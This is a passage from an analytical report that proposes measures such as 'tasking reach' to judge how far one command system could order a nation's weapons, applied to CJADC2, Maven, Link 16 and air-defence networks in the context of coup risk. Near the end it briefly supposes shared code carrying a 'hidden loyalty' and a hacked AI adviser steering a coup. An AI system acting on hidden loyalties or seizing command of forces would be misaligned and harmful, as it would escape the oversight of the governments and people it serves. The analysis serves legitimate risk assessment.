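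Even the improved measure only forecasts which side will win a battle. It assumes that the command nodes are on the same side as the force they command, which an analyst of coups cannot take for granted. λ is also the same whether a command node is a group of officers or a computer program.

### Two services and ten shooters

Tasking reach, the first of the four conditions, is simpler to calculate. An analyst divides the number of shooters that a system can give orders to by the total number in the force. Automated tasking reach has the same denominator but counts only the shooters that would act without any person approving, sending or confirming the order. Neither is a standard military measure. A force usually has several systems that send orders, so the relevant figure is the widest reach of any one system.

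In a hypothetical country with two armed services, service A has three sensors and six shooters, and service B has two sensors and four shooters. Officers at each service's own headquarters send all of that service's orders. The country has 5 × 10 = 50 possible sensor-shooter pairs. While the services are separate, A connects 3 × 6 = 18 of them and B connects 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of 26. The widest tasking reach is 60%, because officers at A's headquarters can order six of the ten shooters.

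The services then install a gateway, a device or program that translates messages between networks that could not otherwise exchange them. It passes tracks in both directions, so every shooter can now receive data from every sensor, and all 50 pairs are connected. The widest tasking reach is still 60% because the gateway does not pass orders.

Next, a shared software layer replaces the two headquarters systems. A program in this layer can send an order to any of the ten shooters, so its tasking reach is 100%. Seven of the shooters have crews who act only after their local commander confirms the order. The other three carry out the program's orders without waiting for confirmation, so automated tasking reach is 30%. Later, during a war, the government drops the confirmation requirement for those seven to save time.

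| Arrangement | Connected pairs | λ | Widest tasking reach | Widest automated tasking reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate services | 26 of 50 | 2.26 | 60% | 0% |
| Gateway shares tracks | 50 of 50 | 2.66 | 60% | 0% |
| Shared layer, seven confirmations | 50 of 50 | 2.66 | 100% | 30% |
| Shared layer, no confirmations | 50 of 50 | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |

The number of connected pairs and λ both jump when the services install the gateway, then stay the same. By these measures, the country finished integrating its forces before the shared layer existed, but the changes that would matter most to a plotter come afterwards. If the old headquarters kept running alongside the shared layer, the number of loops would double to 100 and λ would rise to 3.16, so λ would be higher in the version of the force with a backup.

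The difference between the gateway and the shared layer also exists in real air defence. The National Academies describe a Navy Aegis radar that reports tracks to an Army Patriot radar, the kind of exchange a gateway provides. They contrast this with a joint headquarters that pools data from Aegis, Patriot and radar aircraft to control and coordinate all of them. Analysts could call both integrated air defence, but only the second gives one headquarters influence over every system.

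A real calculation requires some decisions that the example avoids, such as whether to count only the orders a system is permitted to send or all the orders it is technically able to send. A network might carry an air commander's order to forces that Air Force doctrine does not allow him to redirect. Permitted reach is the relevant figure for a law-abiding commander, while only technical reach would limit a hacker or a disloyal program. Publishing both figures would be useful because the difference between them shows how much depends on people following the rules.

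An analyst must also decide what counts as one shooter. If a submarine and a small drone each count once, a country with thousands of drones could have a tasking reach near 100% through a system that controls none of its major weapons. An analyst can avoid this by calculating reach separately for each type of force, or for the forces within a few hours of the capital. The type of order also matters, because a system that can transmit orders to move but not to fire could still help a coup by sending loyal troops away from the capital.

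### Data, and the effect of keeping score

The data for some of these measures is harder to obtain than for others. Assessors need to know in detail how a system was built to place it on the LISI scale. To use NATO's dimensions, they have to interview commanders, watch an exercise or study message logs. For the network measures, analysts need a map of which nodes can send data to which others, and for λ they must also know each node's role. Kasunic and Anderson suggest checking connectivity by counting the messages that units send and receive, and choosing the sample carefully if the network runs only some of the time. An incomplete map can be seriously misleading, because one missing link between two otherwise separate networks may change nearly every route between them.

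Measuring tasking reach requires less data about the network as a whole but more about each shooter. For every shooter, somebody has to list the systems whose orders it accepts, the credentials those systems need, and the points at which a person must act. Interface specifications, access lists and operating procedures contain most of this information. An armed force could also measure its own reach directly by sending a harmless test order to every shooter and counting how many respond, and how many do so without human action. The result would be out of date as soon as an administrator changed the permissions. Outsiders will rarely see such data, so they have to rely mostly on the indirect indicators.

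Kasunic and Anderson point out that staff in large organisations know which measures affect promotion and credit, and act accordingly. They see this as an opportunity, and pass on a list of measures that could encourage managers to connect their systems. The list includes the number of systems certified as interoperable by testers, the number of people trained to use particular systems, and the time it takes to set up a network for a joint task force. By contrast, CJADC2 lacked agreed measures of progress when GAO reviewed it.

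Each of these measures can improve while the network stays the same. A programme office that needs more certificates can start with the systems that are easiest to certify. Certificates may also go out of date, because later changes can stop systems from working together, so Kasunic and Anderson recommend testing systems continuously. A manager can raise the connectivity index by excluding isolated nodes. For example, a force of ten nodes, with six fully linked to one another and four isolated, has 30 of 90 possible connections, for an index of 0.33. If the manager declares the four isolated nodes to be outside the programme, the force has 30 of 30 possible connections, and the index rises to 1.

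The list also includes the time or the number of people needed to produce an air tasking order. A manager would see a smaller staff producing the same order as a gain in productivity, but someone worried about coups would see it as a warning, because there are fewer people who might refuse.

Tasking reach could also be inflated or understated. A contractor selling a shared layer has reason to count every shooter that appears on the screen, including those the system can't order. A government that wants to appear cautious could add a confirmation button to all ten shooters in the example and report an automated tasking reach of 0%, even if the crews press the button without reading the order. It could also split the shared layer into two systems with different names and report that neither reaches more than 60% of the force, while keeping both under common control.

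## What do the Pentagon's milestones for joint command and control show?

CJADC2, as the Pentagon defines it, can never be finished. In briefings from 2020 to 2024, which GAO summarised, the officials in charge called it a capability to sense, make sense and act across all domains and with partners. They said it was not, among other things, a programme with a fixed cost, schedule and performance benchmarks, or a concept with a single end state. Anyone assessing its progress therefore has to rely on smaller events, such as a declared capability, an experiment or a budget request, few of which show who can give orders to whom.

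### From a slogan to a "minimum viable capability"

The Pentagon set out the goals in 2019 under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). It was concerned that most units could not get enough data to find and attack large numbers of targets quickly. In January 2020 the Deputy Secretary of Defense chartered a team from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands to coordinate the work. According to GAO, the team wrote a reference architecture in 2020, a strategy and an implementation plan in March 2022, and later campaign plans for 2027 and 2030. During this work it dropped the idea of "every sensor-to-every shooter", and its briefings came to describe CJADC2, as the effort was later called, as not "primarily sensor-to-shooter".

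In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined", the military term for operations with allies, to the name of JADC2. Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*, reported that Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), said the change signaled that American forces always fight alongside partners. The new name widened the goal but did not itself connect any systems.

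The Pentagon declared its first CJADC2 capability in February 2024, calling it a "minimum viable capability". In the software industry, where the phrase originated, it means the simplest version that people can use. *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) describes the capability as existing software applications and data feeds that engineers had connected. Officials said that combatant commands were using it but did not say exactly where. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments behind it, said the deputy secretary had asked for it six months earlier. He added that the combined data had produced new insights without any new programmes.

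Six months is enough time to join databases and give staff a new display, but hardly enough to refit ships, aircraft and launchers to accept orders from a new source. The milestone is therefore better evidence that headquarters were sharing data than that any of them could give orders to more forces. Officials also presented it as a signal to China, which gave them reasons to make it sound impressive and to keep the details secret.

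### Which of the 12 functions concern orders?

Eight months later the team finished the requirements document, which names 12 functions in four areas. Functions 1 to 3 cover situational awareness, 4 to 6 cover planning, 7 to 9 cover directing forces, and 10 to 12 cover operations with allies. The table below reorders GAO's list by depth of connection.

| What the functions concern | Functions, with their numbers in the document |
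|---|---|
| Sharing and analysing data | Exchange and analyse data with the intelligence agencies (1); compare the people needed with the people available (2); keep persistent tracks of targets (3); share data with allies (10) |
| Planning and recommending | Bring together the joint force's actions for decision-makers (4); generate courses of action and select the best (5); fit plans to those of higher headquarters (6); include allied forces in recommendations (11) |
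| Giving orders and following them up | Distribute control and manage authorities, such as rules of engagement (7); send mission-type orders to subordinates and partners (8); monitor whether they achieve their objectives (9); inform and direct allied commands and forces (12) |

Only the last row bears directly on tasking reach, and its four functions have conflicting implications for it. Function 8 distributes decisions, because a mission-type order leaves the method to the subordinate. Function 9 provides reports that a commander needs to decide what to order next, but it sends no orders. Function 12 combines informing allies with directing them, so a programme office could meet the informing half by sharing a map.

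Analysts of coups should watch Function 7 most closely, because a system that manages authorities keeps the record of who may give which orders. Someone able to edit that record could widen a headquarters' permitted reach without connecting any new launchers. If the software enforces the record, the edit would also widen the headquarters' technical reach.

The document gave the services a clearer target, and officials from the military departments told GAO that they welcomed it. But it is an incomplete measure. GAO's summary does not specify how many units any function must reach, or whether a person or a program would issue the orders. A force in which a colonel writes each order could meet function 8, as could a force in which software sends them all.

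### What the auditors found

The House Armed Services Committee asked for GAO's audit in its report on a defence bill for fiscal 2023. The auditors worked from December 2022 to April 2025. They read strategies, plans and briefings, some of them classified, and interviewed officials from the coordinating team, the CDAO, the services and all 11 combatant commands. They compared their findings with federal standards for internal control, which call for measurable goals and regular checks against them. This is a good way to find out whether managers know what they are building, but it can't establish how many systems are connected, because the auditors relied on documents and interviews and didn't test the networks.

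The managers mostly did not know and had no framework to go by. Some Air Force and combatant command officials said the team's documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Officials at several commands, including the one for the Pacific, asked for guidance on which efforts to prioritize, since so many addressed the same problems.

GAO's examples of the commands' own projects suggest what integration meant in practice. European Command had a system for exchanging data with allies, Transportation Command had a logistics dashboard, Space Command had software to combine data from certain space systems, and Special Operations Command had a display of where things were around the world. Of the eight commands' projects GAO listed, only the Pacific's Joint Fires Network had carrying out strikes as part of its stated purpose.

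By the auditors' standards, this separateness caused delay and waste. It also limits how much of the force anyone could take control of through one system. This protection is unplanned, and each project that joins the systems removes some of it.

### Barriers that keep systems apart, and one that could join them

Several of the obstacles in the audit come from classification rules and have little to do with engineering. Command-and-control data is often highly classified because it can show where forces currently are, and each classification level may be confined to certain networks. The NOFORN label also bars all foreigners from seeing an item. GAO heard of one database with this label that was critical to the security partnership between the United States, Britain and Australia. The military departments can classify data, but that power does not let them move it between levels.

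Allies complicate matters further. The United States may have agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, but officials cannot put those two on the same network if they have no agreement with each other. Progress on this has been uneven. In *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network*, Williams (2026) reported in late October that recent exercises suggested the Army and its foreign partners were getting closer to a single-screen system. A week later, in *The Pentagon’s IT agency wants to bridge network gaps in the Pacific*, Williams (2026) quoted the regional command's deputy commander as saying that the old ways of connecting with partners were "simply no longer sufficient".

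Proprietary interfaces are a commercial barrier. If a contractor controls the interface through which other programs reach its data, the government may need the contractor's help to connect or update software. Officials from several organisations also told GAO they worried that one contractor's AI software, which the CDAO was using in its experiments, could lead to "vendor lock", where the Pentagon cannot leave a supplier without great cost or disruption.

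Dependence on a supplier affects the four conditions differently from the other barriers. Secrecy rules and incompatible interfaces keep systems separate, whereas a single supplier can join them quickly because all its customers use the same software. This also brings the systems closer to common control, so the same purchase may both speed up integration and raise the risk of lock-in.

GAO recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and an effort to identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first. It argued that its capability portfolio management, a process for overseeing related investments as a group, would supply the necessary information once it matured. GAO accepted that this could largely work if it included clear guidance and a way to track progress.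 GAO lists all three recommendations as open, meaning it has not confirmed any action on them, though the Pentagon may have taken some.

### Experiments and the number of targets

The CDAO tests connections in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of events about three months apart, 12 of which had taken place by the time of the audit. Each event focuses on a particular mission or region, uses live data on operational networks, and builds on the one before. The three themes are cooperation between combatant commands, finding and attacking targets across services, and sharing data with allies. Tools that work become available to ordinary users, which makes the series better evidence than a demonstration that engineers dismantle afterwards.

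GAO found that the lessons from the experiments were harder to spread than the tools. Some important officials knew little about the experiments. Officials at XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs its own series of experiments, said that the lack of written guidelines made it hard for other units to copy their results.

Central Command claims a tenfold rise in the number of targets it could act on in a day. GAO gave no starting figure, so an outsider cannot tell whether the command went from 10 targets to 100 or from 100 to 1,000.

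Even an exact figure would measure how fast a headquarters handles targets, not its tasking reach. Suppose a headquarters commands ten launchers and handles five targets a day because its staff retype every position. After engineers connect the databases, it handles 50 a day but still commands ten launchers. If it then gained the ability to order another 90 launchers to fire but had no additional targets for them, its tasking reach would rise tenfold while the daily count stayed at 50.

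A second tenfold figure comes from the 2026 war with Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Palantir-built Maven platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it puts at ten times what had been possible before Maven. This figure is for targets struck, while the earlier one is for targets a command could act on, so neither confirms the other.

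The number of strikes also depends on much besides software. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's figure. The software presumably did not get worse, but planners may have prepared many of the early targets in advance, and the supply of aircraft, munitions and remaining targets would affect the rate throughout.

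Large exercises are another source of milestones. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), a staff article in The Watch, a US Strategic Command publication, dates the move from experimentation to operational capability development to 2025. Its evidence includes two exercises and two companies' product announcements. One exercise, in Nevada in November, covered automation of the kill chain and included British and Canadian participants. The other, Project Convergence Capstone 5, involved more than 6,000 people from six countries. Exercises like these can show that a connection is possible, but neither could show whether units still use it six months later, on an ordinary working day and with their own staff.

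### Maven becomes an official programme

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that gave CJADC2 the main product it had lacked. It directed the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. According to CSIS, Feinberg called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy, moved oversight of Maven to the CDAO, and asked the Pentagon's chief technology officer to consider a CJADC2 programme office as Maven's permanent home. *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson, 2026) reported that the Army would manage all the Maven contracts. Every combatant command was already using the software, so the memo changed how Maven was funded and managed before it changed what users saw.

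DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for one budget line, Mission Command Applications, for fiscal 2027, up from $240 million in 2026 and just over $103 million in 2025. The Pentagon plans to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the four years after that. About three quarters of the 2027 sum would expand access to Maven. The budget line also pays for engineers to add data sources, for outside companies to build applications on Maven, and for cloud computing.

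CSIS gives a different total for the same year, $2.3 billion, because it counts Maven and the Joint Fires Network together. GAO reports a request of more than $1.4 billion for all CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025. These totals cover different sets of programmes, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

The single budget line grew roughly eightfold in a year, but this is weak evidence of any change in tasking, because a licence lets a person log in without giving a launcher a new source of orders. Budget officials attributed the increase to Maven's change of status from a "rapidly deployed product" to a programme of record. The request is better evidence of common control. If the Pentagon spends $1.5 billion to put more staffs on one company's platform, more of the force will depend on that company's software, whatever the staffs use it for.

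The proposal in the 2027 budget documents to consolidate command-and-control software onto "a single pane of glass" within a year is also a sharp change of direction. CDAO officials had earlier told GAO that there would be no single data repository or integration layer across the Pentagon. Both statements can be true, because a shared screen does not require a shared database, but the earlier one described a much looser arrangement than the one the Pentagon now wants to buy.

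### The proposed office and the missing test results

The Pentagon has also considered creating an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine Maven with the Edge Data Mesh in one "Enterprise C2 Suite", according to DefenseScoop. The mesh, which Anduril is developing under a $100 million agreement, moves data between separate networks with little delay. An official quoted by MeriTalk called it a bridge between the commands and the systems the services are buying for units in the field.

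That combination would matter more to tasking reach than another 10,000 Maven logins. Maven's users are mostly in headquarters and the mesh extends towards the units that fight, so one office would manage both ends of the path between them. That path could carry orders as well as data, although nothing published about the plan establishes that it would.

The plan's status was unclear in August 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that month that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of Maven at the CDAO and, according to unnamed sources, of work related to the new office. A Pentagon official said only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". The official did not directly answer questions about how far CJADC2 had been integrated across the commands, or whether all of them could use Maven's latest technology.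 GAO had reported 16 months earlier that the Pentagon could not track its progress.

Independent tests could settle some of this. Feinberg's memo, quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for Maven. In the same month, the Pentagon's operational testers published their yearly report to Congress on how systems perform in realistic conditions, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its chapter on department-wide programmes has an entry for the older Global Command and Control System – Joint but none for Maven. The report covers the year before the memo, so the omission does not break the memo's promise, but outsiders must still rely on officials' statements about a system that forces were already using in a war.

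The testers also say they are leading efforts to coordinate assessments of kill chains that cross service boundaries. These assessments could be the best milestones. A tester who follows one target from an Air Force sensor to an Army launcher can record which system sent the order, who approved it, and what the launcher's crew did when the link failed. One test would cover a single chain, but 50, chosen from different services and regions, would begin to show how much of the force depends on the same node.

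### The Joint Fires Network

Of the fielded and nearly fielded systems, the Joint Fires Network is the most obviously connected to orders. "Fires" is the military word for attacks with weapons such as missiles and artillery. The Pentagon's research and engineering office developed the prototype with the Pacific command, and it was becoming a programme of record when GAO reported. GAO's table first calls it a "fires-informing decision network", which sounds like a way to share information, and then describes it as a way for commanders to "plan and execute fires across services and partners". The U.S. Air Force, whose command and control programme office includes the network's joint office, writes of "aligning fires tasks".

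These descriptions span all three depths of connection. A network that aligns fires tasks might check that the Navy and the Army aren't about to attack the same ship, or it might assign the ship to one of them and send the order. One system's reach extends across both services only in the second case.

Declaring the network operational at a dozen headquarters would not distinguish between the two cases. A more useful milestone would be the network's tasking reach in each service and its automated tasking reach. The Pentagon could give both figures to Congress and GAO while keeping them secret from its adversaries.

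## What does the spread of tactical data links show?

The Joint Fires Network is recent, but air controllers have been sending orders to aircraft by data link since the Cold War. The main tactical data link in the United States and allied countries is Link 16, which connects fighters, radar aircraft, warships, air defence units and headquarters. Governments and manufacturers publish the number of Link 16 terminals, the radio sets that platforms carry, so this indicator is easier to obtain than most. But the same terminal handles both tracks and orders, so the number of terminals doesn't reveal how much they are used for each.

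### Taking turns on one radio network

Users of a Link 16 network transmit one at a time, in time slots so short that the exchange seems continuous. Each second has 128 slots, and each slot can carry an accurate description of one aircraft track, according to *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*, a 2005 report by the American research organisation RAND. A terminal transmits in its own slots and listens in the others, so a single message reaches every participant within range. All the terminals switch frequencies in the same secret pattern, which makes the network hard to jam.

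Planners assign the slots before a mission, in groups for different purposes. One group carries tracks, for example, and another carries instructions to aircraft. A radar station with slots only in the first group can send a fighter the enemy's position but cannot direct it to attack. The slot plan therefore helps determine who can give orders, and planners can change it without buying or moving any radios.

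Link 16 signals travel in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. A message can go further if another participant relays it by repeating it in a later time slot, but this uses some of the network's capacity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Warfare in Transition* describes how the US Air Force turned refuelling tankers into relays after the September 2001 attacks, so that distant aircraft could exchange data with air operations centres. The tanker crews could also see who was nearby and needed fuel.

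### Which messages are orders?

Link 16 messages have standard formats, each identified by the letter J and two numbers. Some common formats show how closely Link 16 combines information and orders.

| Message | What it contains | Is it tasking? |
|---|---|---|
| J2.2 | An aircraft's own position, identity and status | No |
| J3.2 | A track of another aircraft | No |
| J10.2 | The state of an attack, so that others know a target is taken | No |
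| J9.0 | A command from one command unit to another, such as to engage or cease fire | Yes |
| J12.0 | A mission for an aircraft, often with a target | Yes |
| J12.1 | A heading, speed and altitude for an aircraft to fly | Yes |

Suppose a controller aboard a radar aircraft wants a fighter to intercept a bomber whose track is already on the fighter's display. The controller sends a J12.0 message that refers to that track, and the fighter's terminal automatically confirms receipt. The pilot sees the assignment and replies that he will comply or that he cannot. The fighter is within the controller's tasking reach, but it does not count towards automated tasking reach, even if a program wrote the message, because the intercept does not begin until the pilot acts.

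The StormBreaker glide bomb, which has no pilot to consult, can receive a new target position or an instruction to abort over Link 16 while it is falling. This is a very limited kind of automated tasking, because a person has already chosen to release the bomb and its remaining flight lasts minutes.

Counting all J12 messages would overstate the number of orders, because fighters also use one J12 message to show each other the targets on their own radars. Not every terminal can handle every message, either. Engineers have interpreted the standard differently on different platforms, and each platform needs software in its mission computer to display an assignment and let the crew reply. As a result, two aircraft with identical radios may be able to exchange tracks while only one of them can take orders.

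### F-15s with and without the link

The best-known evidence for the value of Link 16 comes from an Air Force trial that Congress requested in the mid-1990s. F-15 fighters flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock air combat, some with voice radio alone and some with Link 16 as well. A radar aircraft supported them each time. The engagements ranged from two fighters against two to eight against 16, and the opposing side always had only voice radio.

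| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 enemy aircraft "killed" per loss | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

The link multiplied the kill ratio by about 2.6 in both conditions. To explain why, RAND modeled the opening moves of a fight between four fighters and four opponents. A controller speaking on a voice channel can pass about three track updates every ten seconds, so describing all four enemy fighters takes about 13 seconds. By then the first description is ten seconds old, which RAND treats as useless for a fast dogfight. Pilots must also turn the words into a mental map while listening for the next report, whereas Link 16 shows them the map on a screen.

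Pilots told RAND's researchers that they used the time they saved to fight. Under the usual tactics, half the fighters were wingmen who mostly guarded their leaders against unseen attackers. With the link, a wingman knew where everyone was and could attack too. Pilots could also approach from a better angle before their own radars detected the enemy, or chase an opponent towards colleagues waiting with their radars off.

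The kill ratios are much stronger evidence than this explanation of them. RAND had no records of the decisions pilots made during the trial. It formally interviewed two pilots who had used Link 16, one of them a key participant in the trial, and discussed its findings with four more. In its model, decision quality rose from 0.20 to 1.00, but this score reflects only whether the pilots' information was good enough for the new tactics. RAND cautions that the scores rank the two groups and do not measure how much better the decisions were.

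Other differences could account for part of the gain. The sorties were part of regular pilot training, so the crews with the link may have been more experienced, or keener to make new equipment look good. A sample of 12,000 makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't remove consistent differences between crews. Some of the gain may also come from the cockpit display rather than the link. The opponents never had a data link, so the advantage would presumably shrink against an enemy with a similar network.

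Even if the link produced all of the improvement, the trial gives little support to the idea that more terminals mean more central control. The radar aircraft could direct fighters before and after the change. Pilots described a shift away from central control, with wingmen choosing targets they would previously have left to someone else. An air force that buys Link 16 for this reason will have more connected aircraft and more people making decisions.

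### How many terminals are there?

The most useful official total is for the Multifunctional Information Distribution System (MIDS), a family of Link 16 terminals whose original version the United States developed with France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The programme office had bought and fielded over 14,800 terminals by March 2022, according to the Department of Defense's *MIDS SAR*, one of the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on major purchases. *Multifunctional Information Distribution System (MIDS)*, a page by the US Navy's aviation procurement command, NAVAIR, calls MIDS the most widely fielded Link 16 family in the world.

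Manufacturers give more recent figures. L3Harris (2026) says it has 20,000 Link 16 terminals and 3,500 terminals for another link installed across more than 150 platforms, by which it must mean types of platform. Its competitor Data Link Solutions has delivered over 9,000 Link 16 systems to more than 50 nations, and in January 2026 received a $248 million order from the US Navy for hundreds more terminals, according to Seapower's *Data Link Solutions Awarded $248M Navy Contract to Deliver Tactical Radio System* (2026). These totals should not be added together, because both companies make MIDS terminals, which the Pentagon also counts.

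None of the totals can be converted into the share of shooters that have a terminal, because radar aircraft and command posts may carry terminals too, and some terminals are spares or sit in laboratories. The number of countries doesn't measure common control either, since fifty nations can own compatible radios while each keeps its own slot plans, encryption keys and chain of command.

New orders are also misleading, because many of the radios replace old ones. The current American model, MIDS JTRS, is designed to fit in the same space as its predecessor and do the same job, so an air force that swaps one for the other has the same number of participants as before. But it gains capacity, because the new model can receive on four Link 16 networks at once and can run a second, faster kind of network. The Department of Defense describes these two features as foundations of the Navy's system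 for letting one unit fire on another's data. This added capacity is the most important change in the programme, but the headline number doesn't measure it.

### Relays in orbit

Satellites could extend the range of Link 16 without new radios in the aircraft. The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, is building a constellation in low orbit to relay military data. Its acting director told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*SDA Readies for Prime Time with First Operational Satellite Launch*) that existing radios, which reach a couple of hundred miles, could use the satellites to communicate from Hawaii to Guam.

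The agency first connected to a Link 16 network from space in November 2023. Over three demonstrations, operators synchronised the satellites with ground radios and sent them several tactical messages, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Eglin cyber unit helps demonstrate communication system in space*. The ground station was in an allied country. Link 16 uses frequencies close to those of civil navigation aids, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SDA Demonstrates Link 16 from Space for First Time Ever* reports that a dispute with the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted broadcasts in American airspace. Later tests in Florida found no effect on air traffic, according to Defense Daily's *SDA Sees Path Forward To Begin Testing Space-Based Link 16 Connectivity*, and the agency hoped this would allow routine testing in the United States.

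The Pentagon considers the experimental satellites a success. It said in its reply to a GAO report that they had sent Link 16 from space to the ground, aircraft and ships, according to Via Satellite's *Pentagon Says SDA Meeting Minimum Viable Product, But GAO Notes Problems* (2025). In the same reply, it described the coverage as "periodic regional access", so a commander could not have relied on it at any given hour.

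The first operational batch, which is meant to fix this, will have 126 relay satellites and concentrate on the Pacific (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first 21 went up in September 2025, and 63 were in orbit by mid-July 2026, but the laser links between them were still unproven (Space Daily, *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites*, 2026). The July launch followed a delay, and Congress was considering whether to dissolve the agency into the rest of the Space Force (Novelly, *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*, 2026). In August the agency's director said that checks on the newest satellites were going much faster after a slow start (Jewett, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, 2026).

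The Space Force's *Space Development Agency completes successful launch of First Tranche 1 satellite* gives 2027 as the start date for an initial Link 16 service for forces in the field. That date may slip. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO concluded from persistent delays across the Pentagon's major weapon programmes that their schedules tend to be too optimistic.

If the service works, it could change tasking reach more than another 10,000 terminals would. Today a headquarters in Hawaii normally redirects a fighter near Guam through a controller or a relay much closer to the aircraft. With a satellite relay, it could send the assignment directly. The number of terminals would stay the same, but the headquarters might go from having no aircraft within its direct technical reach to having every suitably equipped aircraft in the region. People would still decide whether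 the headquarters had permission to send such orders and slots to send them in.

### Gateways and aircraft without pilots

Several American aircraft also use links that are incompatible with Link 16 radios. The F-22 and F-35 each have their own link that is harder for an enemy to detect, and the two links are incompatible with each other. In a 2021 test, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft carried a gateway that let an F-22 and several F-35s exchange data in flight. For years the Air Force has also flown converted business jets carrying gateways that translate between different links and radios for troops and aircraft below.

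A gateway that forwards only tracks leaves tasking reach unchanged, as it did for the two hypothetical services. Engineers could later set it to forward mission assignments too, if the second link has an equivalent message. A photograph of the gateway, or an announcement that it had connected two fleets, would not show whether it forwards assignments.

Uncrewed aircraft make the distinction more pressing. In June 2026 Boeing's MQ-28, a jet drone designed to accompany crewed fighters, took part in the Valiant Shield exercise in the western Pacific. *Boeing's MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft in Valiant Shield* (Edwards, 2026) lists eight types of aircraft that the drone operated with, including two versions of the F-35, and reports Boeing's statement that no such drone had previously joined a multinational exercise of this kind. Operating together could mean that the crewed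 aircraft gave the drone orders, exchanged tracks with it, or shared airspace with it under a common plan.

A drone that receives a mission assignment has no pilot aboard to reply. If a remote operator reads and approves the assignment, a person still decides, as in a crewed fighter. But if the drone's own software accepts it, the same standard message becomes automated tasking. A hundred terminals in drones that accept assignments automatically would matter more to a plotter than several thousand in aircraft whose pilots can refuse.

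### Firing at a target that someone else can see

A Link 16 track is usually good enough to tell a ship where to point its radar, but guiding a missile takes faster and more precise data, which the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) supplies. Ships and radar aircraft with CEC exchange individual radar measurements, whereas Link 16 sends only the finished track. Each unit uses the same software to combine all the measurements, so every unit gets the same picture. If one radar loses the target behind a headland, measurements from another fill the gap.

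A destroyer can then launch at a low-flying missile that is still below the destroyer's horizon, because a radar aircraft overhead can see it. This is about as tight as a connection between sensor and shooter gets, and in Nutwell's terms the units are integrated, since the shot fails without the remote data. But the destroyer's own crew, or the combat system they have set up, decides whether to fire, and the radar aircraft does not command the ship. Ten ships with CEC could all have excellent data from every sensor while each ship still controlled only its own launchers.

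The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) goes further towards shared control. In the older arrangement, a Patriot air defence battery has one radar, one control station and several launchers that work as a set. If the radar fails, the launchers are useless. IBCS puts radars and launchers on a common network, and its software helps operators choose an available launcher for each target. The Army has also connected IBCS to the Navy's network, CEC. In a July 2021 test in New Mexico, a gateway passed a Marine Corps radar's data from CEC to IBCS, and a Patriot missile hit a target simulating a cruise missile.

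Crews already fire Patriot launchers remotely, with nobody at the launcher to confirm the shot. IBCS changes how many launchers one control station can use. In a hypothetical battalion of four batteries with six launchers each, each station can fire six of the 24 launchers, or 25%, under the older arrangement. If the Army connects them all to IBCS and gives one operations centre access to every launcher, the widest tasking reach within the battalion is 100%. An adversary who captured that centre would gain four times as many launchers as from capturing one of the older stations, but the battalion could also better survive losing a radar or station. A count of Link 16 terminals would not show this change, because IBCS connects its launchers over a separate network.

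Some air defence systems can also fire without waiting for a person. On warships with the Aegis combat system, the crew can set conditions in advance, such as a minimum speed and a course towards the ship. They also choose whether, when a tracked object meets those conditions, the system alerts an operator, prepares a shot and waits for approval, or launches by itself. Patriot has an automatic mode too. Designers included these modes because a sea-skimming missile can leave a crew well under a minute to respond.

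This is automated tasking, but of a narrow kind. The software compares objects in the air with conditions set by the crew and assigns interceptors to the ones that match. It doesn't send the ship anywhere or pick targets in a city. Each system can fire only its own ship's weapons, so even if 50 ships all switched to automatic, no single system would control the fleet.

Shared code or a shared false track could tie those systems together. The ships run related software, so a flaw or a hidden loyalty in that code could appear on many of them. This would be a form of common control. Separately, if a compromised sensor reported an airliner as a fast missile and several ships accepted its data, each might decide independently to fire. The sensor would have caused the shots without sending an order, much as the hacked adviser in Davidson and colleagues' scenario influences a coup.

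### Better figures than a terminal count

Terminal counts can show that a force has too few data links to task many machines quickly through them, which would limit what a central system could do by this route. A high count rules out that limit but leaves nearly everything else unknown, including how many terminals would work under jamming.

Tasking reach and automated tasking reach, calculated from the shooters that accept machine-sent mission assignments, would be more informative. In a hypothetical force of 1,000 shooters, 900 have Link 16, but only 600 can receive and display a mission assignment. Of those 600, 40 are drones that carry out the assignment without human approval. Ten regional controllers each direct 60 shooters, including four of the drones.

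| | Before satellite relay | After satellite relay and a new slot plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shooters with a terminal | 90% | 90% |
| Widest tasking reach | 6% | 60% |
| Widest automated tasking reach | 0.4% | 4% |

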